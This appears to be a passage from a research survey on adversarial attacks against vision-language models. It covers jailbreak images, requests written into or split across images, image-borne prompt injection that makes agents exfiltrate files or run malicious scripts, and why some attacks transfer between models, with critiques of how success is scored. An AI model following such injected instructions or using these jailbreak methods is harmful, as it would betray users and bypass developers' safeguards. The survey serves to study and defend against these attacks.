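*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker is an ordinary customer who supplies both the image and the text, sends one message, and cannot inspect the model. At most, he can adjust a few settings, such as how random the wording is. He may want forbidden knowledge, or he may just press the model for advice on an important decision without considering that it could be wrong.

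They also give a formal definition. Let $Q$ be a forbidden request, $J(Q)$ a disguised version of it, and $M$ the model. Let $O(Q, R)$ be 1 if the response $R$ achieves what $Q$ asked for, and 0 otherwise. Then $J$ is a jailbreak if

$$\Pr\left[O(Q, M(J(Q))) = 1\right] > \Pr\left[O(Q, M(Q)) = 1\right].$$

This sets two requirements. The response must help with the original request, so a fluent answer to some other question does not count. The disguise must also work more often than asking plainly. If a model already answers a forbidden question one time in five, an image that gets an answer at the same rate is not a successful attack. Many published success rates leave out one or both requirements.

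The definition doesn't limit how much the attacker may change the image, because the attacker has nobody to hide the change from. Carlini and colleagues therefore set no real limit in their 2023 experiments. They started from random noise and reported the size of the change only to show how little change was enough.

A small budget can still help researchers measure how fragile a model is. But a developer can't conclude that a model is safe from its own users just because it resists every change of up to 8/255. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about defences that assume small changes.

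The budget matters more when the picture has to stay recognisable, for example when someone disguises a forbidden picture to get it past a filter. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) studies both situations. It allows any pixel values when there is no picture to preserve, and otherwise looks for a single small change that works on any picture of the same kind. Malicious users would rarely need the small change, because they can send a different picture.

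### Optimised images

One way to make a jailbreak image is to optimise it by output matching, as in the caption attacks, but with harmful text as the target instead of a false caption.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on the small open VLMs LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The images made all of them produce chosen toxic words in every attempt. By contrast, the better of two text-only attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a language model with safety training.

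That low rate is weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues tested the text attacks on cases where they knew a solution existed. They created these cases by using brute force to find inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a particular rare word. The better attack solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could alter ten times as much text. Images are easier to attack partly because the available methods for searching text are poor.

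Qi and colleagues showed that a single optimised image can be universal, meaning that it can jailbreak a model across many harmful instructions. They optimised the image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. They then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | No limit |
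|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2% | 61.5% | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% |

The image also worked for disinformation and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover. In two of the four categories, the image limited to 32/255 did better than the one with no limit, so the limit was not what constrained the attack. With an ordinary image (first column), the model already complied with between a fifth and a half of the requests, so the attack accounts for only part of each success rate.

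To test how widely such images work, Tu and colleagues followed Qi and colleagues' method to build jailbreak images on three open models, then tried them on all the models in their benchmark. On the three models they had attacked directly, toxic output became 2.1 times as likely as with clean images, but across all models the increase was only about 5%.

The misleading images described earlier were much more general, fooling every open model at least 35% of the time at the larger budget. Tu and colleagues explain that a jailbreak is harder because the output has to fit the toxic instruction, while a misleading image succeeds if it produces any unrelated description.

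The comparison isn't quite fair. Models also misdescribed some of the unaltered photographs, and many of the models used CLIP encoders related to the one under attack, while the jailbreak images were fitted to particular complete models. The result still shows that an attacker who can make many models misread a picture can't necessarily make them obey a harmful request.

Adding vision may also have made these models easier to attack through text. Tu and colleagues compared four language models with the VLMs built on them, using 100 harmful requests and no images. The language models complied with 1.3% of the plain requests on average and the VLMs with 6.8%. When they added text optimised against each model, the averages rose to 77.5% and 94.8%. But one pair of models accounts for most of each gap. For example, optimised text worked on one Llama 2 chat model 23% of the time and on the VLM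 built from it 86% of the time.

### Written and split requests

An attacker can also put the forbidden request in the image as written text and pair it with a harmless-looking prompt. FigStep uses this method, which requires no optimisation or access to the model's weights. Gong and colleagues argue that it works because safety training taught the language model to refuse harmful requests when they arrive as typed text, but not when they arrive as vectors computed from an image.

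The FigStep paper tested six open models on 500 questions in ten forbidden topics. Its attack succeeded on 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% for typed questions. In a smaller test on 50 questions, three models received the same words either entirely as text or partly in a picture.

| Model | All typed | Request in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 30% | 90% |
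| CogVLM | 0% | 82% |

The wording was the same in both conditions, so moving the request into the picture made the difference. But not all of that difference comes from a failure of safety training. CogVLM produced little harmful output on text-only questions because it misunderstood them, often replying that the image contained no such information, rather than because it refused them.

Gong and colleagues count a question as a success if any of five attempts produces a forbidden answer. This suits the threat model, since a malicious user can try again, but it gives higher rates than averaging over single attempts. One attempt was enough for about 60% of the questions on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed on about 99% of questions. The actual rates were 90% for MiniGPT-4 and 82% for CogVLM, so the attack must have failed much more consistently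 on some questions than on others.

In a split request, neither the image nor the text looks harmful alone. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) describe two versions in *Seeing the Threat*. In the first, the attacker divides a harmful request between the text and the image, for instance by putting the action in the text and the object in the picture. In the second, the image and text are each complete and harmless, and become harmful only together. For example, a question about mixing two products is harmless beside a photograph of flour and sugar, but not beside one of two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed. A filter that checks the picture and the text separately could pass both.

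Attackers can combine these methods. Gong and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4V and GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2024, using a variant of FigStep that splits the written request into harmless-looking pieces.

### Three ways to count successes

Most studies count a response as a success if it is toxic, if it contains no refusal, or if it is both harmful and useful to the attacker. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to forbidden questions:

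| Response | Number | Toxic | No refusal phrase | Harmful and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 | no | no | no |
| Writes something irrelevant | 30 | no | yes | no |
| Insults the user without helping | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Calmly gives the instructions | 20 | no | yes | yes |
| **Success rate** | | **10%** | **60%** | **20%** |

Toxicity is easy to measure automatically. Besides judging answers by hand, Qi and colleagues used Perspective API, which scores text for traits such as insults, threats and profanity. They tested MiniGPT-4 on 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of outputs with at least one toxic trait rose from 34.8% with an ordinary image to 66.0% with the unlimited attack. This measure is reasonable if the feared harm is abuse, but poor for dangerous instructions, because they can be worded politely.

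Simple word lists also produce false positives. In one of the text attacks by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help. Their check counted the reply as toxic solely because it contained a swear word. They found fewer than ten such cases, but warned that later studies would need better definitions once attacks succeeded more often.

Checking for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", is just as easy, but an image that makes the model output nonsense will score well, because nonsense doesn't contain those phrases.

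Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, require output that is "harmful-yet-helpful", meaning it would help the user achieve a harmful aim. This criterion is closest to the formal definition above, but it requires a judge who understands the response. They had Claude 3 Opus rate each response from 1 to 5. They also tried two classifiers built to detect harmful output, but set them aside because the classifiers' verdicts often differed from their own. Gong and colleagues used no automatic judges and reviewed 66,000 responses by hand.

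### The dispute over a claimed success

Niu and colleagues optimised an image on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that it also jailbroke models it was not optimised on. The success rates were 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer in their own experiments and offer several conjectures about why the results differ.

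Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the scoring. They say Niu and colleagues counted as a success any output that did not begin with a phrase from a list of refusals. Niu and colleagues also describe three kinds of success and add them together: a harmful answer, a partial answer mixed with a description of the harmful picture, and a repetition of the request. Repeating the request gives the attacker nothing new. The optimisation also started from harmful pictures, such as a grenade, so a model that simply described the picture might have raised the success rate.

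Niu and colleagues also gave no refusal rates for the models without the attack. One of their examples of a successful transfer was a request to LLaVA for a fake news article about a political candidate. With the jailbreak image, the model wrote about a candidate accused of diverting a charity's money. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image, and it wrote about a candidate accused of spending campaign funds on holidays and gifts. Because LLaVA complied without the image, the example is no evidence that the image had any effect.

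Random variation is another problem. Schaeffer and colleagues saw success rates fluctuate by about 10 percentage points in many models because the models' outputs are partly random. Many of the differences that Niu and colleagues report between experimental conditions are only about 5 points. The rates they report for LLaVA are also close to those of Schaeffer and colleagues' own models without any attack.

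These objections undermine the evidence for transfer, but they don't prove that no transfer occurred. The fake news request is a single example, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure ordinary refusal rates for mPLUG-Owl2 or MiniGPT-v2, where the claimed success was highest. Still, a success rate of 59% means little without the ordinary refusal rate. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the image with a perturbation limited to 16/255 elicited disinformation 58.9% of the time, compared with 48.9% for an ordinary image.

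### Scoring in two stages

Ren, Dras and Naseem propose a way to separate failures of safety from failures of understanding. In the first stage, a judge sorts each response into one of three groups: refusals, responses that don't follow the instruction, and successful attacks. The shares add up to 1:

$$P(\text{refusal}) + P(\text{not following}) + P(\text{success}) = 1$$

The older formula, success = 1 − refusal, counts the middle group as successes. In the second stage, the judge rates how specific and useful each harmful response is on a five-point scale, which is converted to a score between 0 and 1. The judge also sorts refusals into hard ones, which give nothing, soft ones, which give only general background, and partial ones, which fulfil part of the request. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The majority of its three verdicts decided each case, and a person checked the difficult ones.

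They applied this to four open models and four sets of attacks. These are the shares of responses that fully complied:

| Attack | InternVL 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 VL | LLaVA 1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image | 2% | 2% | 19% | 9% |
| Request written in the image (FigStep) | 22% | 60% | 48% | 4% |
| Request divided between image and text | 75% | 72% | 63% | 3% |
| Innocent image and text, harmful together | 83% | 81% | 52% | 3% |

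Llama's results show why the middle group matters. On FigStep, it refused 12% of the requests in some form, complied with 4% and failed to follow 84%. Qwen complied 15 times as often, but the older formula would make Llama look much less safe, with a success rate of 88% against Qwen's 60%. Many of Llama's irrelevant responses said it couldn't identify people, so a list of refusal phrases might count some of them as refusals and give a figure below 88%. Llama's 4% isn't evidence of good safety training either, because a model that misunderstands most requests is not much use to honest users.

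Partial refusals are still hard to classify as successes or failures. LLaVA partially refused 30% of the FigStep requests, and counting these as successes would raise its attack success rate from 48% to 78%. Ren, Dras and Naseem consider a refusal that includes some information a good response to many less serious requests. But their instructions to the judge define a partial refusal as one that fulfils part of the request, and part of a dangerous answer may be enough for an attacker.

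They take the low rates for optimised images as a sign that newer models handle such attacks better. They may be right, but they don't describe optimising the images against each model's own weights. If the images came from other models, the 2% may only show that the attack didn't transfer. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked open models directly, the optimised image succeeded every time.

The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. The ETH Zurich team got explicit pictures past the filters of 2026 image generators by disguising them as dolls. But that attack relied on misrecognition, so it doesn't show whether the same systems would obey a harmful request written in an image or split between image and text.

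Better scoring also can't settle which requests a model should refuse. Three of FigStep's ten topics are legal, financial and medical advice, which commercial assistants often give with a warning. When Gong and colleagues typed their questions to MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, it answered 67% on the three advice topics and only 5% on the other seven. Most of its apparent failures were therefore answers that many users would welcome. Ren, Dras and Naseem found that leaving out professional advice lowered the success rates in their tests too. They also mention a test item that shows a picture of yarn and asks for a suitable gift for a mother, where it is unclear whether a model that recommends the yarn is reinforcing a stereotype about women or just suggesting a present.

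## Where do images that carry hidden instructions fit?

Prompt injection through an image has the same victim as a misinformation attack, an honest user. A third party plants an instruction in a picture, and when the user shows the picture to a model, the model follows the instruction instead of the user's request. An injection can change the model's behaviour without changing how it recognises the picture. If the picture shows a lake, a model might describe a desert after a misrecognition attack, whereas after an injection it can describe the lake correctly and then recommend a fraudulent investment.

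Injection also resembles a jailbreak because the model does something its developer tried to prevent, but in an injection the user never asked for it. The survey by Jain and colleagues lists injection under the category "control".

Injecting instructions gives an attacker more freedom than causing misrecognition does. In the ETH Zurich study of deployed assistants, any harm had to come from a model's honest answer about an image it had misrecognised. A model that follows a hidden instruction could, in principle, write anything.

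### The experiments of 2023

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried three ways to put an instruction into a picture, and only output matching worked. Writing the instruction in the picture as text failed on the two open models they attacked, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Encoder matching also failed. The image encoder and the language model's word vectors are trained separately, and the researchers could not find an image whose vectors came close to those of a written instruction.

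They used it in two ways. One image made PandaGPT write a phishing message. Other images exploited the fact that a chatbot rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If $x_1$ is the user's first message with the image, $y_1$ the model's reply and $x_2$ the user's next message, the second reply is

$$y_2 = \theta(x_1 \,\|\, y_1 \,\|\, x_2),$$

where $\theta$ is the model and $\|$ joins the pieces together. The image made the model write the attacker's instruction into $y_1$. The instruction then stayed in the history, and the model obeyed it in later replies. For example, LLaVA went on answering questions about a picture, but talked like a pirate.

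These were proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported no success rates, set no limit on the changes to the image, and opened every image conversation with the same question. The user could also read the instruction in the model's first reply. Their more lasting point is that a chatbot with no internet access is still exposed, because the user brings the image to it.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, measured how reliably such images work. They attacked a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, using its weights, and looked for one image $x$ that would produce a chosen behaviour $B$ whatever the user typed:

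$$\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

Here $C$ is a large set of user messages, $M(x,c)$ is the model's output for image $x$ and message $c$, $B(c)$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two outputs. They trained images for four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What counted as success | ε = 8/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen output | The exact sentence, which sends the user to a malicious website | 99% | 100% |
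| Leaked context | A valid command that emails the user's message to the attacker | 73% | 100% |
| Overridden safety training | A reasonable attempt to fulfil a harmful request | 92% | 64% |
| False belief | Answers that fit the Eiffel Tower having moved to Rome | 5% | 85% |

Bailey and colleagues report that all four attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the false-belief attack reached that level only with no limit on the changes to the image. With changes limited to 8/255, it succeeded on one of 20 test questions. With an unaltered image, the success rates were 0%, except for 4% on harmful requests.

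False beliefs may be harder to implant because the attacker has no fixed text to aim for. Bailey and colleagues first gave the model a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome and recorded its next-word probabilities. They then trained the image to reproduce those probabilities without the written instruction. With the best image, the model repeated the claim and also gave an answer consistent with it, naming the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

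One method produced all four behaviours, but they belong to different threat models, so knowing how an image was made is not enough to tell which threat it poses. Users who want forbidden output would use the safety-training image themselves. The chosen-output and leaked-context images harm an honest user through injection, and the false-belief image spreads misinformation.

### Spin and spam in a plausible answer

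Users will soon become suspicious of a model that gives the same answer to every question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore set two conditions in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. For a question $p$ about an image $x$, the answer $y$ must serve the attacker's aim $z$, written $\alpha(y, z) = 1$, and must also suit the question, written $\beta(p, x, y) = 1$.

The researchers chose 12 aims, including a positive tone, a political slant and spam, and 15 ordinary photographs. For each photograph, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and answered them in the way the attacker would want. The researchers used 40% of these question-answer pairs to train the altered image with PGD, at a perturbation budget of 32/255, and kept the other 60% for testing. The models were MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

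The table gives success rates for the four aims closest to real propaganda and fraud. The figures in brackets are for an unaltered image with the same instruction typed out. Every rate was 0% when the image was unaltered and the instruction was not typed out.

| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican slant | 45% (22%) | 18% (27%) | 27% (13%) |
| Democratic slant | 38% (15%) | 15% (37%) | 37% (10%) |
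| Spam for Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency scheme | 51% (36%) | 33% (9%) | 49% (1%) |
| A malicious link | 22% (11%) | 25% (9%) | 31% (1%) |

The image often did better than the typed instruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the image recovers abilities that later training had suppressed in these models. But the comparison is uneven because they optimised each image on dozens of example answers and did not tune the typed instruction.

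The attacks worked less well for other aims. The share of LLaVA's answers with a negative tone rose only from 3% to 5%, and InstructBLIP's fell from 26% to 18%. Some aims needed no attack, since all three models already answered in English. Images built on MiniGPT-4 did not make GPT-4o's answers more positive, as 23% had a positive tone, compared with 28% for unaltered images.

ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture. Zhang and colleagues report this separately from the success rates, but most of the successful answers must also have been relevant. If 25% of LLaVA's answers contained the link and 95% were relevant, at least 20% contained the link and were relevant.

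Relevance is a weaker standard than plausibility, though. In one example, when a user asked what the red of an apple represents, LLaVA answered that it stands for the blood of Americans who died for freedom. This answers the question, but most users would find it strange. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people find such answers convincing.

### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

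Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured separately whether an altered image changed a model's answer and whether the attacker's message appeared in it. Their attacker controls only the pixels and wants a short phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", to appear when an honest user asks an ordinary question. The experiment had three stages:

1. Optimise an image from scratch so that a group of two, three or four open models answers many different questions with the phrase.
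2. Pass this image through AnyAttack, an existing network that turns it into a faint pattern, and add the pattern to an ordinary picture at a budget of 16/255.
3. Ask the models 15 harmless questions about the original picture and the altered one, and compare each pair of answers.

The experiment used seven phrases and seven pictures. The three groups contained 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 models, counting repeats, so there were 7 × 7 × 9 × 15 = 6,615 pairs. The experiment tested only models from the group used for optimisation, which favours the attacker.

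A program compared the wording of the two answers and counted a pair as disturbed if their similarity was below 0.85 out of 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged how much the meaning had changed and whether any of the attacker's content had appeared.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed wording | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, according to the AI judge | about 3,080 | 46.6% |
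| Any trace of the attacker's content | 50 | 0.756% |
| The phrase or a close relative, such as "account number" for "card number" | 19 | 0.287% |
| The phrase itself, exactly or almost exactly | 2 | 0.030% |

Liu and Lao describe the gap between disturbance and injection as roughly 90-fold:

$$\frac{66.4}{0.756} \approx 88$$

The gap for the phrase itself is about 2,200-fold. In one passage, the paper derives the 90-fold figure from the judge's 46.6%, but that percentage would give a gap of about 62-fold.

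A single attack success rate would have hidden this difference. For the same answers from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the rate could be 100% if any disturbance counted, or 0.09% if only the phrase did. A disturbance may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a model from reading an invoice, but one who wants to send users to a website has almost entirely failed. Counting every reply without a refusal as a jailbreak creates the same kind of scoring problem.

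#### Problems with the disturbance rate

The 66.4% is an average over four models with very different results. Three of them gave disturbed answers in 98.6% to 100% of pairs, and the fourth, BLIP-2, in none of its 2,205. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's design, which compresses an image into 32 vectors, may filter out the attack. But they also report that BLIP-2 just repeated the question whether or not the image was altered, so its result can't show whether it would resist the attack when answering. Without BLIP-2, the disturbance rate is about 99.5% and the injection rate 1.1%. The ratio between them stays at 88 because BLIP-2 added nothing to either count.

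Liu and Lao report no test with random noise of the same strength, so some of the disturbance might come from visible grain in the picture rather than from the attack. The judge also rated many of the changes as minor. All of Qwen2-VL's answers counted as disturbed, but only 56.2% had changed substantially.

#### Problems with the injection rate

Some of the 50 traces may be coincidences. Thirty-one are only loosely related to the attacker's phrase. In one, the phrase was a claim about a rigged election and the answer contained the word "PRESIDENT". In a stronger case, the phrase asked for a card number, and a model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. But a model that misreads a bill might invent an account number anyway. Liu and Lao could test this with their own data by checking how often models gave an account number for the same bill when it had been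 optimised for an unrelated phrase.

Even the two clearest cases are open to doubt. In both, Qwen2.5-VL gave the address www.example.com when asked to extract the text from a screenshot of code. Programming examples often use this address as a placeholder, so a model guessing at illegible code might produce it by chance.

The judge may also have missed some injections. Liu and Lao compared its verdicts on 110 pairs with those of a "human labeller" that was in fact another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed well on injection, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that two AI models applied the rules similarly, but not that people would agree with them. DeepSeek missed two of the three partial injections that Claude had identified and two of the six weak ones. If it missed the same shares everywhere, the true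 number of traces would be about 100. The gap would still be large, at about 44-fold, though this estimate rests on only nine examples.

#### Which attacks the result covers

The result applies to this particular attack on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues made a larger model write an exact sentence 99% of the time with half the perturbation budget by optimising the final image directly. In *VisInject*, the optimised image first passes through AnyAttack, which was never trained to preserve a phrase. Liu and Lao believe much of the wording is lost at this step, but they report no success rates for the optimised image alone, so their explanation is untested.

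They also argue that published success rates of 60–80% come from confusing disturbance with injection. The studies they cite don't support this well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported no rates, and Schlarmann and Hein counted a targeted attack as successful only if the whole target caption appeared. The distinction still matters when a study counts any changed answer as a success.

### When the model can act

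An agent is a model that can take actions, such as clicking, sending emails or running commands. An attacker who uses an image to inject an instruction into an agent doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the action itself does the harm. The user may never see the image, since an agent can come across it while browsing. But the attacker may need more exact control over the model's output, because a command with one wrong character may do nothing, while a slanted answer can work in many wordings.

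In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed attacks from the image to their effects on the computer. They placed an altered image on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that led to those pages. The attacker's aims included copying private files, changing settings and stopping services, all on isolated test machines. The researchers ran 120 cases on each of five open models and measured success at three points.

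| Model | Wrote the attacker's text | Agent software accepted it as an action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis 7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA 8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The attack never achieved its aim on UI-TARS, although UI-TARS would have looked like the most vulnerable model if the study had measured only text. Liu and colleagues observed it clicking in the wrong places and repeating actions, so the attack may have failed more because of these errors than because the model resisted it. A more capable agent with the same weakness could be at greater risk.

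In *VisInject*, most of the loss came before the attacker's words appeared. Here the model usually wrote the attacker's command but often did not carry it out. Part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may come from the change of setting, because Liu and colleagues measured the text on saved screenshots and the actions on live pages.

In some successful attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then finished the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

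The attacker in this study had major advantages. Liu and colleagues optimised each image on the model they attacked, with a budget of about 32/255, and the image had to appear at an exact place on the screen. In a separate test, the model wrote the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts when the image was in the right place, and in none of 96 when it was moved. Bailey and colleagues had met a similar difficulty. A square covering 7% of the picture produced their chosen sentence 95% of the time when its position was fixed, but they needed a square covering 51% when the position varied.

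Attackers don't need such precision if the model reads instructions written in the image. This approach failed on the open models of 2023, which were poor at reading text in pictures. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, made it work on current commercial models by adding a line of readable text to images of documents while the user asked an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made the exact unauthorised tool call the attacker wanted in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 85%. In 90–99% of cases in a separate test, the three models revealed private information they had been told to protect.

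Chen and colleagues let the attacker know the user's question and revise the text over up to 50 rounds, with 32 versions in each. When they reused successful text on a different document with a different question, the tool-call rate fell to 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. They also sent an image and a text message to a real agent, OpenClaw, through Discord, and got it to download and run a malicious script. The message also contained an injection, so the image did not cause this alone. But in a simulation of the same setting, adding an image to the text raised the success rate on GPT-5.5 from 0% to 90%.

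Criminals have begun to try prompt injection on agents too. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The emails carried invisible instructions for AI agents that read or summarise mail. These instructions were in the emails' text, not in an image.

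## Why do some image attacks carry over to other models while others do not?

Misrecognition attacks often transfer to models the attacker has never had access to, while optimised jailbreak images usually work only on the models they were built on. The most likely reason is that different models recognise pictures in similar ways, so if one model mistakes an image for an ambulance, others tend to as well. Most jailbreak images depend on how one particular model responds to meaningless patterns. Some newer jailbreak images transfer between small open models, but they have barely worked on leading commercial models.

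### Forty models and almost no transfer

The main evidence that jailbreak images don't transfer comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who also disputed an earlier claim of transfer. They studied more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built by combining six language models with three kinds of vision encoder. They optimised each image for 50,000 steps by output matching, with harmful and useful answers as the targets, and let every pixel take any value. They summed the loss over many requests and every model under attack.

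The images jailbroke every model they were optimised on within 500 optimisation steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. They had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as a single model needed, but it didn't jailbreak any model outside the group.

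Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between models that started out identical and differed in one detail of their training. Claude 3 Opus rated the attacked model's answers 4.5 out of 5 on average, which converts to about 87.5% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

| How the tested model differed from the attacked one | Score without the attack | Score with the jailbreak image |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
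| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Connector trained alone first, then with the language model | not stated | no transfer |

Attacking eight near-copies of the target together raised the target's score almost to the maximum, except for the model in the last row. This method would rarely help against a commercial assistant, because outsiders don't have near-copies of it. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model may be more exposed.

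Schaeffer and colleagues report that they tried hard to find transfer and failed, but they do not claim that it is impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

### Misrecognition attacks transfer much better

The ETH Zurich team misled commercial assistants with altered photographs, without access to the assistants' weights. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer on a larger scale. Its method, O-Attack, used three public CLIP models to alter 1,000 photographs to match randomly chosen target pictures, without querying the victim models. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture above 0.5 out of 1.

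With a perturbation budget of 16/255, O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. On six of the ten, the average fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the budget was halved to 8/255.

Misrecognition attacks don't transfer automatically, though. Nie and colleagues ran older methods on the same ten models.

| Method | Surrogates | Average success |
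|---|---|---|
| COA | One CLIP model | 0.6% |
| AnyAttack | Three encoders | 2.1% |
| M-Attack | Three CLIP models | 36.2% |
| O-Attack | The same three CLIP models | 77.1% |

In early 2025, someone who had tried only the first two methods might have concluded that misrecognition attacks don't transfer to commercial models. So if one way of optimising jailbreak images fails, that is only limited evidence that other ways will fail too. A jailbreak also has to meet a stricter standard of success, as Tu and colleagues pointed out.

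### Are there too many possible images?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may offer the optimiser too many options. A well-known text attack, GCG, adds about 20 tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the number of possible additions is

$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104}.$$

A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is

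$$256^{786{,}432} \approx 10^{1{,}890{,}000}.$$

There are so many possible images that the optimiser can easily find one that exploits the quirks of a single model, or of eight models at once. This would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

But the number of options can't explain the difference by itself, because misrecognition attacks also alter pixels and they do transfer. A budget of 16/255 leaves up to 33 levels for each value, which gives about $10^{1{,}190{,}000}$ possible versions of a photograph of the same size. That is far closer to the number of unrestricted images than to the number of text additions.

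It may still be part of the explanation. Successful misrecognition attacks restrict the search in other ways, for example by requiring the altered image to work after random cropping and on several encoders. Restrictions like these work well when the attack's goal means the same thing to every model, such as getting the image recognised as an ambulance.

### What do the encoders share?

Some attacks may also carry over to other models because vision encoders share low-level representations of features such as edges and textures. An attack that disturbs these representations in one encoder would then disturb them in others.

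Nie and colleagues found similarities at a higher level. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two open VLMs and compared the last five layers of each, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is the vector that a layer computes for one photograph, minus the layer's average, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if two layers arrange the photographs in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. Some late layers of the CLIP and VLM encoders were more alike than their final layers. O-Attack therefore uses several late layers, and its large advantage over M-Attack suggests that the shared high-level information helps an attacker.

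Nie and colleagues compared only late layers, so their result doesn't rule out low-level similarities, such as in how models process edges and textures. But these similarities alone could hardly explain why models from different companies describe the same attacker-chosen target.

Shared encoder representations also can't explain why jailbreaks fail to carry over. Many of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had the same encoder, and the training they describe changed only the connector and the language model. Two such models should compute the same vectors from a jailbreak image. Since the image worked on one and not the other, the obstacle must come after the encoder.

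### The connector

The connector seems to be that obstacle. The attack failed completely on the near-copy whose connector was first trained alone, even though everything else started out identical. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this extra stage amounts to starting the main training with a different connector.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed this idea into a theory. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, whereas attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations line up. Suppose one model computes $w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is its internal vector for the input $x$. A second model gives identical outputs but stores the information in rotated form, as $Q^{-1}\varphi(x)$, and reads it with $Q^\top w$. Any change to $x$ affects both models equally. If an attacker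 instead adds $\delta$ to the internal vector, the output changes by

$$w \cdot \delta \;\text{ in the first model and }\; w \cdot Q\delta \;\text{ in the second.}$$

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first model has an effect on the second whose average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions. Half the time, the effect on the second model is in the wrong direction.

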